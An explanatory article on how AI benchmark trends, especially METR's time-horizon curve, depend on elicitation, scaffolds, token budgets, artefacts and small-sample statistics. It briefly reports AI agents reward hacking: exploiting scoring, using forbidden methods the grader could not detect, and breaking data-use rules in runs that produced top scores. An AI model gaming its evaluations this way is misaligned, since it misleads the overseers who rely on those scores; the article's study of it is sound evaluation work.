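# Extrapolating AI capability trends from a few benchmark runs, and how elicitation affects them

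## What a benchmark curve records and why it can rise

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. AI researchers test successive models on the same benchmark and plot the scores against the models' release dates. Forecasters extend the resulting curve to estimate when AI systems will be able to do work they cannot do yet.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problem reports in open-source Python projects, rose from 40% to over 80% in one year, according to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Extrapolating from a rise like this requires knowing what caused it. The models may have improved, but the testers may also have learned to get more out of models of the same quality, allowed them longer attempts, or used a faulty test.

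### How one point is made

A run is one attempt by one AI system at one task. Anthropic's engineers, like many others, call it a trial. A grader, often a program, checks the result, for instance by testing whether the system's code passes a set of tests. The tasks together make up the task suite, which has to stay the same across models for scores to be comparable. A model's output varies between runs, so testers repeat each task several times and average the scores.

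A language model by itself only produces text. To fix a bug, it has to open files, run commands and read error messages, and for that it needs a scaffold, or harness. This is software that gives the model tools, keeps a record of what has happened and feeds the result of each action back to the model. As Anthropic points out, a score for an "agent" is therefore a score for the harness and model together. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each run has a token budget, which is the maximum number of tokens the model may read and write before the run stops.

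Before the runs that count, testers have to work out how to get the model to show what it can do, which is called elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual methods: prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, scaffolds, and groups of model instances that criticise one another. Testers may also fine-tune the model, which means briefly training it further. Nobody can try everything, so the measured score is usually lower than the best elicitation would produce. This difference is called the elicitation gap.

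*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, evaluates a new model. Staff first try the model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold and remove trivial obstacles. They then run it six times on each task in a separate, larger test set, about a thousand runs in all. Afterwards they check whether the token budget was sufficient and whether any run passed by reward hacking, which means exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Separating the two sets matters because tuning on the items that produce the final score is among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, according to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government bodies.

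The thousand runs still need a pass mark and a date. Many tasks give a graded score, so somebody has to decide what counts as success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind METR's best-known curve, based the mark on human performance. On one group of eight-hour research tasks, an AI run passed if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. The paper dates each model by the day its developer first announced it, but the scaffold and budget date from the test. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 by the time of testing, so Kwa and colleagues tested a later model that OpenAI advertises as equivalent and plotted the result at GPT-3's release date.

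### The time horizon

A percentage on one suite is hard to compare with a percentage on another, and it stops being informative once models solve nearly everything. Kwa and colleagues therefore converted scores into a length of time. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a fitted curve puts the model's success rate at a stated level, usually 50% or 80%. People with the relevant skills first do the tasks against the clock. The model's passes and failures then go into a logistic regression:

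p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model passes a given task, and t is the geometric mean of the times taken by people who succeeded at it. The model's 50% time horizon is h, and β is how sharply its success falls off as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability and equals one half at x = 0, so the predicted chance of success is 50% when t = h. The regression fits h and β to each model's runs.

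For a model with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.86, log h − log t is −0.69 on a two-hour task, using natural logarithms. Multiplying by β gives −0.60, so p is 36%. For a five-hour task, p is 20%. For a twelve-minute task, p is 80%, so twelve minutes is this model's 80% time horizon. The formula has only two adjustable numbers, h and β, and together they determine every time horizon. METR (2026) therefore warns, in a note on the measure's limitations, against treating the 20% and 80% horizons as fully independent estimates.

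A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than a person on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't cover every kind of work, because METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight trend line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. If the horizon grows from one hour to four hours in a year, it has doubled twice, so the doubling time is six months. They estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

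### Four causes of a rise

A curve can rise because the models are more capable, testers elicit more from them (with a better scaffold, for example), or the token budget is larger. It can also rise because of a benchmark artefact, which is a change in the score caused by the test or its scoring rather than by the model's ability. Several of these factors often change between one point and the next.

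In a hypothetical case, model A scores 20% on a suite of 50 programming tasks in January, and model B scores 60% on the same suite in December. Between the two dates, the testers adopt a scaffold that lets a model run its code before submitting it, raise the token budget from one million to ten million, and fix three tasks whose graders had rejected correct solutions. The new test environment also accidentally contains the solutions to two tasks, and B finds them. The testers still have access to A, so they retest it, changing one thing at a time.

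| Set-up (invented figures) | Score |
|---|---|
| A, January set-up | 20% |
| A, with three tasks repaired | 26% |
| A, with the new scaffold as well | 34% |
| A, with ten million tokens as well | 38% |
| B, same set-up, no credit for the two leaked solutions | 56% |
| B, as published in December | 60% |

By this calculation, the better model accounts for 18 of the 40 points, the scaffold for 8 and the budget for 4. Faults in the benchmark account for the other 10, because broken graders had lowered the January score and leaked solutions raised the December score. The testers then reverse the comparison by putting B into the January set-up, where it scores 30%. By that measure, the better model accounts for only 10 points. Both figures are correct, because B gains more from the new scaffold and larger budget than A does. Part of the rise therefore comes from the combination and can't be assigned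 to a single cause.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones, so the budget affects the slope of the trend as well as its height. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that changing the scaffold alone changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) expressed the gains from such techniques as the extra training compute needed to raise a score by the same amount. For most of the techniques they surveyed, this was more than a fivefold increase.

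Artefacts can come from mundane details of the test setup. Anthropic's engineers, working with the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, found that under a strict memory limit, a momentary spike in memory use can kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite and switched testing software, its estimates for the same models shifted somewhat, though generally within the earlier margins of error.

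NAAIMES advises scoring every model identically but choosing prompts and settings to suit the purpose of the test. Using one scaffold for all models makes the comparison clean, though it may suit some models badly. Using the best available scaffold for each model gives a fairer picture of what it can do, but the trend then also reflects the testers' growing skill. A constant elicitation gap lowers the whole curve without changing its slope, while a gap that shrinks from model to model makes progress look faster than it is.

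### Where capability ends and elicitation begins

The invented example separates a model from its elicitation. METR (2024) tried to do the same in guidelines for testers, which distinguish "spurious" failures from "real" ones. Spurious failures can have a large effect on the score but have little to do with underlying ability, and they disappear with a bug fix, a better scaffold or a little training. Real failures have no obvious remedy. METR acknowledged that a remedy can help on some tasks and hurt on others, and described its recommendations as informed guesses.

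One of METR's examples of a spurious failure is an agent that submits its answer without checking it, despite having plenty of token budget left. If a developer trains its next model to check, the curve rises even though the scaffold and token budget stay the same. By METR's classification, the developer has only removed an obstacle to elicitation, but a user would be equally right to say that the new model can do things the old one could not.

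Training for long reasoning and tool use raises this problem on a large scale. Developers use reinforcement learning for both, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, note that a rise from 30% to 60% could mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in twenty runs on average has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of 96%. If the model from before this training (the base model) catches up with the trained one when both get many attempts, the training has mostly turned rare successes into frequent ones. *Primitives and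 Paths* (2026) summarises evidence of this sort from Yue and colleagues (2025), but cautions that pass@k is an imperfect proxy for a model's latent capabilities.

Some evidence suggests that training elicits abilities a model already has rather than adding new ones. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) forced a base model to begin its answers to competition mathematics problems with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, and this recovered 35% of the gain from training. For tool use, however, Zhai and colleagues found that training extended what an agent could solve. On questions that require one search to build on another, the trained agent solved five problems in a hundred that the base model had failed in all 64 attempts, and failed one that the base model could solve. A net gain of four problems is weak evidence for a general claim, and both experiments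 used models of at most eight billion parameters, far smaller than many leading models.

Reinforcement learning may add new ability on some tasks and only bring out latent ability on others. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) concludes from controlled experiments that it adds ability only where earlier training covered the task lightly and the practice problems are at the edge of what the model can do. The length of training also seems to matter. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), short training mainly brought out latent ability, while sustained training could add modest improvements in reasoning.

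Forecasts depend on whether training adds new abilities or only makes rare successes reliable. If it only makes rare successes reliable, the base model sets a ceiling, and a rise from this source must end once the model routinely solves the problems within its reach. Plotting scores by release date treats whatever the developer built in beforehand as part of the model and whatever testers add later as elicitation. This convention is workable, but the same gain is reclassified from elicitation to the model when a developer trains in what testers used to supply in a prompt.

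### Runs, tasks and models

Chance also affects the points on a curve, and sample size can mean the number of runs per task, tasks per difficulty level, or models per trend. With more runs, the result depends less on a single lucky or unlucky attempt. With more tasks of similar difficulty, it depends less on which tasks the suite happens to contain. With more models, one or two unusual releases are less likely to tilt the trend line. Having plenty of one doesn't make up for having too few of another.

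Suppose testers give each model ten runs on each of five hard tasks. If a new model always solves one task that its predecessor never solved, the score jumps by 20 points. Another hundred runs on the same five tasks would confirm the jump but wouldn't show how the model would do on other hard tasks. All-or-nothing results like this are common. On tasks about as long as GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that the model passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

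A shortage of tasks at one length can also distort a fitted horizon. The essay *How to game the METR plot* objects to drawing large inferences from "just 14 samples" in one range of task lengths, and cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example. The model passed about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole fitted curve.

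Kwa and colleagues used the bootstrap, which recomputes a result on many random resamples of the data. They resampled runs, tasks and models separately to see how much their forecast depended on the sample of each. Their data held about eight runs for each model on each of 170 tasks, or more than 1,300 runs per model. They said they had low confidence in the trend since the start of 2024, which mattered most for a claim of acceleration, because they had only seven frontier models from that period.

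## Statistical theory: what a few runs and a few tasks can show

Suppose a model succeeds in three of ten runs at one hard task, and a few months later a new model succeeds in six of ten. On a chart, this looks like a doubling. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, covered later, produce counts like these. How much we can conclude from them depends on the number of runs and, separately, on the number of tasks.

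### Ten runs on one task

A model's true success rate on a task is the share of runs it would pass if testers could repeat the task indefinitely with the same scaffold and budget. Three successes in ten runs give an estimate of 30%. A 95% confidence interval shows how far off that estimate could be. It is a range built by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time.

The Clopper-Pearson method gives an exact 95% confidence interval for pass-or-fail results. For three successes in ten runs, the interval is 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes would happen only about 2.5% of the time, and the same is true of three or fewer if the rate were 65%. Six out of ten gives 26% to 88%. For zero out of ten, the upper end is the rate p at which (1 − p)^10 = 0.025, which is 31%, so ten failures in a row don't rule out a model that would pass the task three times in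 ten.

The intervals for three and six successes overlap heavily, but overlap is a crude way to compare two models. Fisher's exact test compares them directly. If the models were equally good, there would be a 37% chance of their nine successes in 20 runs splitting at least as unevenly as three and six. That probability is the p-value, and researchers usually want it below 5% before they call a difference statistically significant. The best estimate is still that the success rate doubled, but a 95% interval for the change, using one of Newcombe's methods, runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 60.

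Ten runs each would rarely settle the matter even if the true rates were exactly 30% and 60%. Fisher's test would then find a significant difference only about one time in eight. A standard approximation gives the number of runs each model needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 39

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Each model therefore needs about 40 runs, or nearer 50 with Fisher's test, which is conservative. The gap between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many runs.

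### Error bars on small benchmarks

In 2024, most benchmark scores came without error bars. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) used ordinary experimental statistics to make five recommendations for AI researchers. They should report a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) with every score, and adjust it when questions come in related groups. They should reduce noise, for instance by asking each question several times, and compare two models question by question. They should also calculate beforehand whether a benchmark is large enough to detect the difference they care about.

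For the interval itself, Miller used the normal approximation, which is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many of the benchmarks that matter most for frontier models are too small for this. Expert-written tasks are expensive, so a suite may have only tens of them. The difference is easy to see with ten runs:

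| Method | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | 2% to 58% | 30% to 90% |
| Wilson interval | 0% to 28% | 11% to 60% | 31% to 83% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 0% to 31% | 7% to 65% | 26% to 88% |

If a model fails all ten of its attempts, the normal approximation gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which rules out any chance of success. Bowyer and colleagues tested methods for calculating intervals on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, where they knew the true success rate. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time but is wider than it needs to be, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one that starts by treating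 every success rate as equally likely.

Bowyer and colleagues' criticism is compatible with Miller's advice for large benchmarks, since Miller assumed a large number of questions and they accept the approximation when there are thousands. For ten runs, the choice of method moves the ends of the interval by a few points, but the comparison of three with six remains unresolved.

*Don't Pass@k*, a 2025 paper on Bayesian evaluation, proposes the simpler rule of declaring a difference only when the two models' intervals do not overlap. This is stricter than testing the difference directly. If one model succeeds in 12 of 40 runs and the other in 24 of 40, their Wilson intervals overlap slightly, although Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.01. A forecaster who follows the rule will raise fewer false alarms but miss some real improvements.

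### Tasks are a sample too

A benchmark suite is a small sample of the wider population of tasks that a forecaster usually wants to know about, such as all programming jobs that take a skilled person two hours.

Let p_i be the model's true success rate on task i. Across the wider population of tasks, these rates have mean μ and variance τ², the between-task variance. The observed rate from K runs on task i varies around p_i with variance p_i(1 − p_i)/K. The within-task variance, w, is the average of p_i(1 − p_i) over the population and comes from chance variation between runs.

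The observed rate on a randomly chosen task thus differs from μ for two unrelated reasons: the choice of task, with variance τ², and the luck of the runs, with variance w/K. Unrelated variances add up, and averaging over T independently chosen tasks divides the total by T:

Var(score) = τ²/T + w/(T × K)

Extra runs shrink only the second term, while extra tasks shrink both.

GPT-5's results on tasks near its time horizon provide a realistic example. METR found that the model always passed a third of these tasks, never passed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it passes the mixed tasks exactly half the time. The mean score is then 0.5, the between-task variance is (0.5² + 0.5² + 0²)/3 = 1/6, and the within-task variance is (0 + 0 + 0.25)/3 = 1/12. With 15 tasks and six runs of each, the variance of the mean score is 1/90 + 1/1,080, so the standard error is 11.0 percentage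 points. With unlimited runs of the same 15 tasks, it would still be 10.5 points.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 15 | 12.9 |
| 15 | 6 | 90 | 11.0 |
| 15 | unlimited | unlimited | 10.5 |
| 30 | 3 | 90 | 8.1 |
| 90 | 1 | 90 | 5.3 |

Ninety runs spread over 90 tasks therefore give an estimate about twice as precise as 90 runs on 15 tasks. But a new task often costs much more than another run, because somebody has to write the task, build its grader and pay people for timed attempts at it. This gives testers a reason to do many runs on few tasks.

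If we only want to know how the model does on those 15 tasks, the between-task term drops out, and six runs per task give a standard error of 3.0 points. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives the formula for agent tests and stresses that measuring performance on a fixed set of tasks is a different goal from estimating it for the wider population of tasks. In the paper's simulated example, 20 tasks with 20 runs each gave a standard error of 7.3 points for the wider population. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points. This error gets worse with more runs per task, because each extra run shrinks the incorrect standard error while the number of tasks stays at 20.

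### Two models on the same tasks

Researchers can estimate the difference between two models' scores more precisely than either score alone, provided both models attempt the same tasks. Miller recommends subtracting one model's result from the other's on each task and calculating the standard error from those differences. Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the between-task variance cancels out.

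To continue the example, suppose a new model always passes the tasks on which the old one had mixed results, and passes half its runs on the tasks the old one never solved. The score rises from 50% to 83%. With 15 tasks and six runs per model on each, the rise has a standard error of 12.9 points if the two scores are treated as unrelated, and 7.5 if they are paired by task. The rise is clearly real, but its size could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 48 points.

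Milletarì and Kundu used 104 simulated booking tasks to compare a model before and after further training. The two scores had standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points, but pairing the results by task gave the 9.3-point rise a standard error of only 1.1. Pairing is especially effective for two versions of one model because they do badly on mostly the same tasks. A forecaster comparing models from different developers should expect a smaller benefit.

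Even with pairing, small suites can't reliably detect small gains. In an example of Miller's formula for the number of questions needed, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions even with no run-to-run noise. With Miller's illustrative variances, 15 tasks with six runs each can reliably detect only differences of at least about 30 points. A suite that size may be enough to detect a steep rise between two models a year apart, but it is far too small to show whether progress between neighbouring models has sped up.

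### Whether the tasks are a random sample

Suppose a model passes six tasks out of six. If the tasks are a random sample of their kind, the exact method gives a lower bound of 54% on the model's success rate on such tasks, because a model with that rate would pass all six only 2.5% of the time (0.54^6 ≈ 0.025). This is a useful result from very few tasks, but it depends on random sampling, and benchmark designers don't sample randomly from all the work of a given kind. They pick tasks that they can specify precisely and grade automatically, and they often take several from the same source.

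A model tends to pass or fail tasks from the same source together. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by filling in templates. When the 100 problems in a test came from 100 different templates, the score's standard deviation across random draws was 2.7 points. When they came from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points. A textbook formula explains most of the increase. With m problems per source, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between problems from the same source. Here ρ was about 0.74, so by the formula 100 problems from ten templates are equivalent to about 13 independent ones.

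The effect is much weaker for the real bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. Qiu estimates that 40 tasks from two of the projects give about as much information as 26 drawn at random from the whole set. No calculation within the benchmark can show that the 12 projects are typical of programming in general. For the six passes out of six, the worst case would be that the tasks were near-copies of one problem. They would then count as one success, and the lower bound would fall from 54% to 2.5%.

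An unrepresentative suite of tasks can also produce a smooth curve. Every model is tested on the same tasks, so a poor choice of tasks shifts many of the points together instead of scattering them. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence that the suite represents the work a forecaster cares about.

The scaffolds used in an evaluation are also a small sample. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) splits the variation in scores on 22 agent benchmarks into parts due to models, tasks, scaffolds and their combinations. It defines reliability as the share of variation that reflects lasting differences, where 1 means a perfectly dependable ranking. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, each a model with its particular scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models, because some models gain more than others from a given scaffold.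 Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.10.

Nine of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each, so the estimates for any one benchmark are rough. The study also concerns rankings rather than the size of an increase in scores. But the point also applies to a curve drawn with one scaffold per model. Testing on more tasks will give a more precise estimate of how each pairing of model and scaffold performs, but it won't determine how much of the difference is due to the models.

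Hierarchical models are the usual way to handle all these layers at once. They estimate a success rate for every task, using results from similar tasks to inform the estimate when a task has few runs. Statisticians call this partial pooling. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes such an analysis of two AI models on several benchmarks. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on success, and changing the agent's prompt had no significant effect. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses the same approach to decide when testers have enough data, since some combinations of model and task give steady results after a few runs and others need many more.

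In simulations of grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that, of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model of the groups produced accurate intervals at all sample sizes. Such methods make error bars more accurate, but they can't supply information about untested tasks. With five hard tasks, a good hierarchical model will mostly show that the uncertainty is large.

### How much agents vary from run to run

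The within-task term matters because agents don't behave the same way each time. To measure this variation, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran six combinations of model and scaffold on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They did this ten times at each of two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. For a single combination, the lowest and highest of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Scores still varied at a temperature of zero, which in theory removes the randomness.

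Tiny differences early in a run can decide its outcome. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then it planned to "search for" a piece of code in one run and to "check" the source code in the other. In the first run, the model looked in a single file and produced a broken patch. In the second, it searched a whole directory and fixed the bug.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many passes through the whole benchmark it takes to detect a given improvement. At the median level of variation, a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a one-point gain takes 36 passes, a two-point gain nine, and a ten-point gain one. Random variation between runs therefore can't explain a rise from 40% to over 80% on this benchmark. It matters much more on a small suite. If each task in a 15-task suite varied as much from run to run as the tasks in this benchmark, the score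 from a single pass would have a standard deviation of almost 9 points, before counting the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

Scores on single tasks can vary even more between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. The typical spread between identical runs was larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the six averages. With three runs each, the weaker of two pairings came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

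How many tasks or runs are enough depends on the purpose. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed completed benchmarks to find how early testers could have stopped and still reached the same verdict on which of two systems was better. With fixed error limits, 15% of the tasks were enough on AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. In this comparison, a lead of one task was enough to decide the final verdict, so close pairs needed almost the full set. Requiring a larger lead changed how many tasks were needed, so a forecaster has to decide how large a change matters before asking whether a sample is big enough.

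### Showing that something is possible

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance. To learn what the best systems can do at all, they propose giving an agent one long, realistic task, helping it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and reading the record of what it did. A single success without help shows that the task is possible.

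In the researchers' own trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it published in Apple's App Store for about $1,000. Humans stepped in five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules, the researchers' safety check or a software crash. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of some login details, so the trial falls just short of an unaided success.

One real success is enough to show that an AI agent can do a task. It rules out a true success rate of zero and refutes any forecast that the task would stay out of reach for years. But the success rate is still almost unknown, because one success in one run gives an exact 95% confidence interval from 2.5% to 100%. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this and add that with so few runs, the variation between runs can exceed the differences between agents, so these trials can't rank models reliably.

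Establishing a trend takes more evidence, because it requires comparing models. Suppose the old model failed all ten runs and the new one succeeded once in ten. That success shows the task is possible, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 1 for the difference between the models, because a single success in 20 runs had to come from one model or the other. If the old model had no successes, the new one would need five in ten runs for the difference to be significant.

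The date of a first success also depends on how hard people tried. A model that passes a task 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten runs and a 92% chance in fifty. If testers make more attempts with each new model, first successes will arrive faster even if the models don't improve. A first success shows that a task was possible by that date, but an older model might have managed it with more attempts or a better scaffold.

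The best results also need closer checking than averages do. In the flight-delay experiment of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, only ten of 312 runs broke the rules on data use, but those ten included the seven highest scores. Excluding them hardly changed the spread between the pairings' averages, but it lowered the best score from 0.83 to 0.77, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The researchers also found that keeping the best rule-abiding result from three attempts reliably gave a better program, even though three attempts were too few to tell which agent was better. Someone who needs only one good result therefore needs far fewer runs than someone who wants to rank the agents.

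First successes can form a fair trend if every model gets the same number of attempts, the same budget and the same amount of human help. The trend then shows pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting pass@k alongside best cases when testers have the resources. It can differ greatly from ordinary performance. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues passed 34% of tasks on an average attempt, 53% at least once in five attempts and 16% in all five. Ten attempts at one task give only one yes-or-no result for pass@10, so a trend in what is possible still needs many tasks.

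## Repeated tests of successive models: METR's software tasks

METR's chart of time horizons is the best-known capability trend in AI. METR's suite has held between 170 and 228 tasks, from a few seconds to about 30 hours long, so the overall trend depends on many tasks. But since late 2025, the estimates for the best models have depended mainly on the longest tasks, and the suite has few of those.

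### Choosing the tasks

Kwa and colleagues took their first 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each set at eight hours. METR wrote the other 66, called "software atomic actions", which take between one and 30 seconds. One of these is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer tasks in the full set, at eight hours, is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

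The short tasks let METR measure old models and extend the trend back to 2019. GPT-3 scored zero on everything in HCAST and RE-Bench, and without the short tasks METR could only plot models from 2023 onwards. Those models gave a doubling time of about six months, or about three months for 2024 models alone, and the estimate was too unstable to extrapolate. The people who wrote the short tasks did so before seeing any model attempt them, then dropped five that more than one person had failed. GPT-2 could not work in METR's scaffold, so Kwa and colleagues assigned it zero on the longer tasks, and its two-second horizon comes entirely from the short ones.

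HCAST's designers aimed for realistic work, whereas many benchmark designers pick problems because current models fail them, which makes models look weak compared with people. Some selection remains, because METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. One of the paper's main authors acknowledged this in METR's note on the measure's limitations. A program must also be able to score every task, which rules out most work that calls for judgement about what a good result would be. None of the tasks involve working with other people or agents.

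### Timing people

METR collected more than 800 timed attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours. For the longer tasks it hired professionals with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same environment as the AI agents, with their screens recorded, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR kept 286 successful attempts from about 460 at HCAST tasks. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the time themselves.

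Counting only successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, because people who would have needed longest tend to give up. The problem is worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded. METR's pay scheme also encouraged people to make a quick guess and move on. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the human participants in the same way as for a model and got about an hour and a half, which they considered artificially low.

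Familiarity with the work matters even more. On a few real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A model with a two-hour horizon is therefore comparable to a skilled newcomer given two hours, and an experienced employee might need only a few minutes for a task that takes the newcomer that long.

If every human time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same, but errors that vary with task length do change it. Kwa and colleagues saw this when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using existing estimates of how long each repair should take. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. METR then timed contractors on four of the repairs labelled as taking less than 15 minutes. The contractors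 took 33 minutes on average, whereas the calculation had assumed about four. Underestimating the time needed for easy tasks had lowered the weaker models' horizons, which made the trend too steep.

### Running the models and checking the results

Most models in the paper ran in the same basic scaffold, which let them execute Python and command-line instructions. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 performed poorly with it, so METR gave them different scaffolds. The scaffold for o1 had the model propose six possible commands at each step, score each one twice, and run the one with the best average score.

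METR tuned these scaffolds on tasks outside the test suite. Engineers spent two to three weeks each on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but made at most minor changes for the other models. Kwa and colleagues therefore describe their results as a reasonable lower bound. METR now chooses a scaffold for each new model from several candidates, including commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, so the trend also includes improvements in scaffolds.

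METR now does six runs per task, down from eight. To find reward hacking, it searches the run records with language models and keywords, and staff also look for suspicious cases themselves. Several people then review each flagged run and decide whether to change its score. In one RE-Bench task, models sometimes used forbidden programming methods indirectly, so the scoring program could not detect them, but Kwa and colleagues found no meaningful effect on their results.

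### From runs to an error bar

Many of the tasks come in families, such as making a 3×3 crossword and making a 5×5 one. To keep large families from dominating, Kwa and colleagues weight each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of four then has twice the total weight of a task that stands alone.

Kwa and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. This method draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within each chosen family and runs within each chosen task. It refits every model's horizon and the trend line to the resampled data, and repeats the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval from 166 to 240.

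The interval for a single model's horizon typically extends a factor of about two in each direction. The interval for the trend is much narrower, because an easy or hard sample of tasks shifts all the horizons together and hardly changes the slope.

The slope also matters most in a long extrapolation. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, whose horizon was 39 minutes. Reaching 167 hours, a month of full-time work, takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years if each takes 218 days. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the forecast date would be one doubling later, or about seven months. If each doubling took twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later.

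### The first trend and its fit

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* first appeared in March 2025, and a later revision added o3. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. An exponential curve fitted well, accounting for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² ≥ 0.96). Linear growth fitted badly, as did hyperbolic growth, in which the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date.

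Kwa and colleagues chose not to fit more flexible curves because they had only 12 frontier models. They also pointed out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. A good exponential fit up to 2025 is therefore no evidence against a later plateau.

The doubling time was stable under many of their other choices. At an 80% success rate, horizons were four to six times shorter, but they doubled every 204 days, almost the same as at 50%. Changing how much each family counted made little difference. The main evidence against a single straight line was o3, which lay further above it than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). This suggested that growth had sped up since 2024, though Kwa and colleagues had too few models to be sure.

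### New tasks, a different slope

In January 2026, METR replaced the suite with a revised version of 228 tasks, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53. The removed and revised tasks generally had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or allowed reward hacking. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched testing software, which accounted for a relatively small share of the changes in the estimates.

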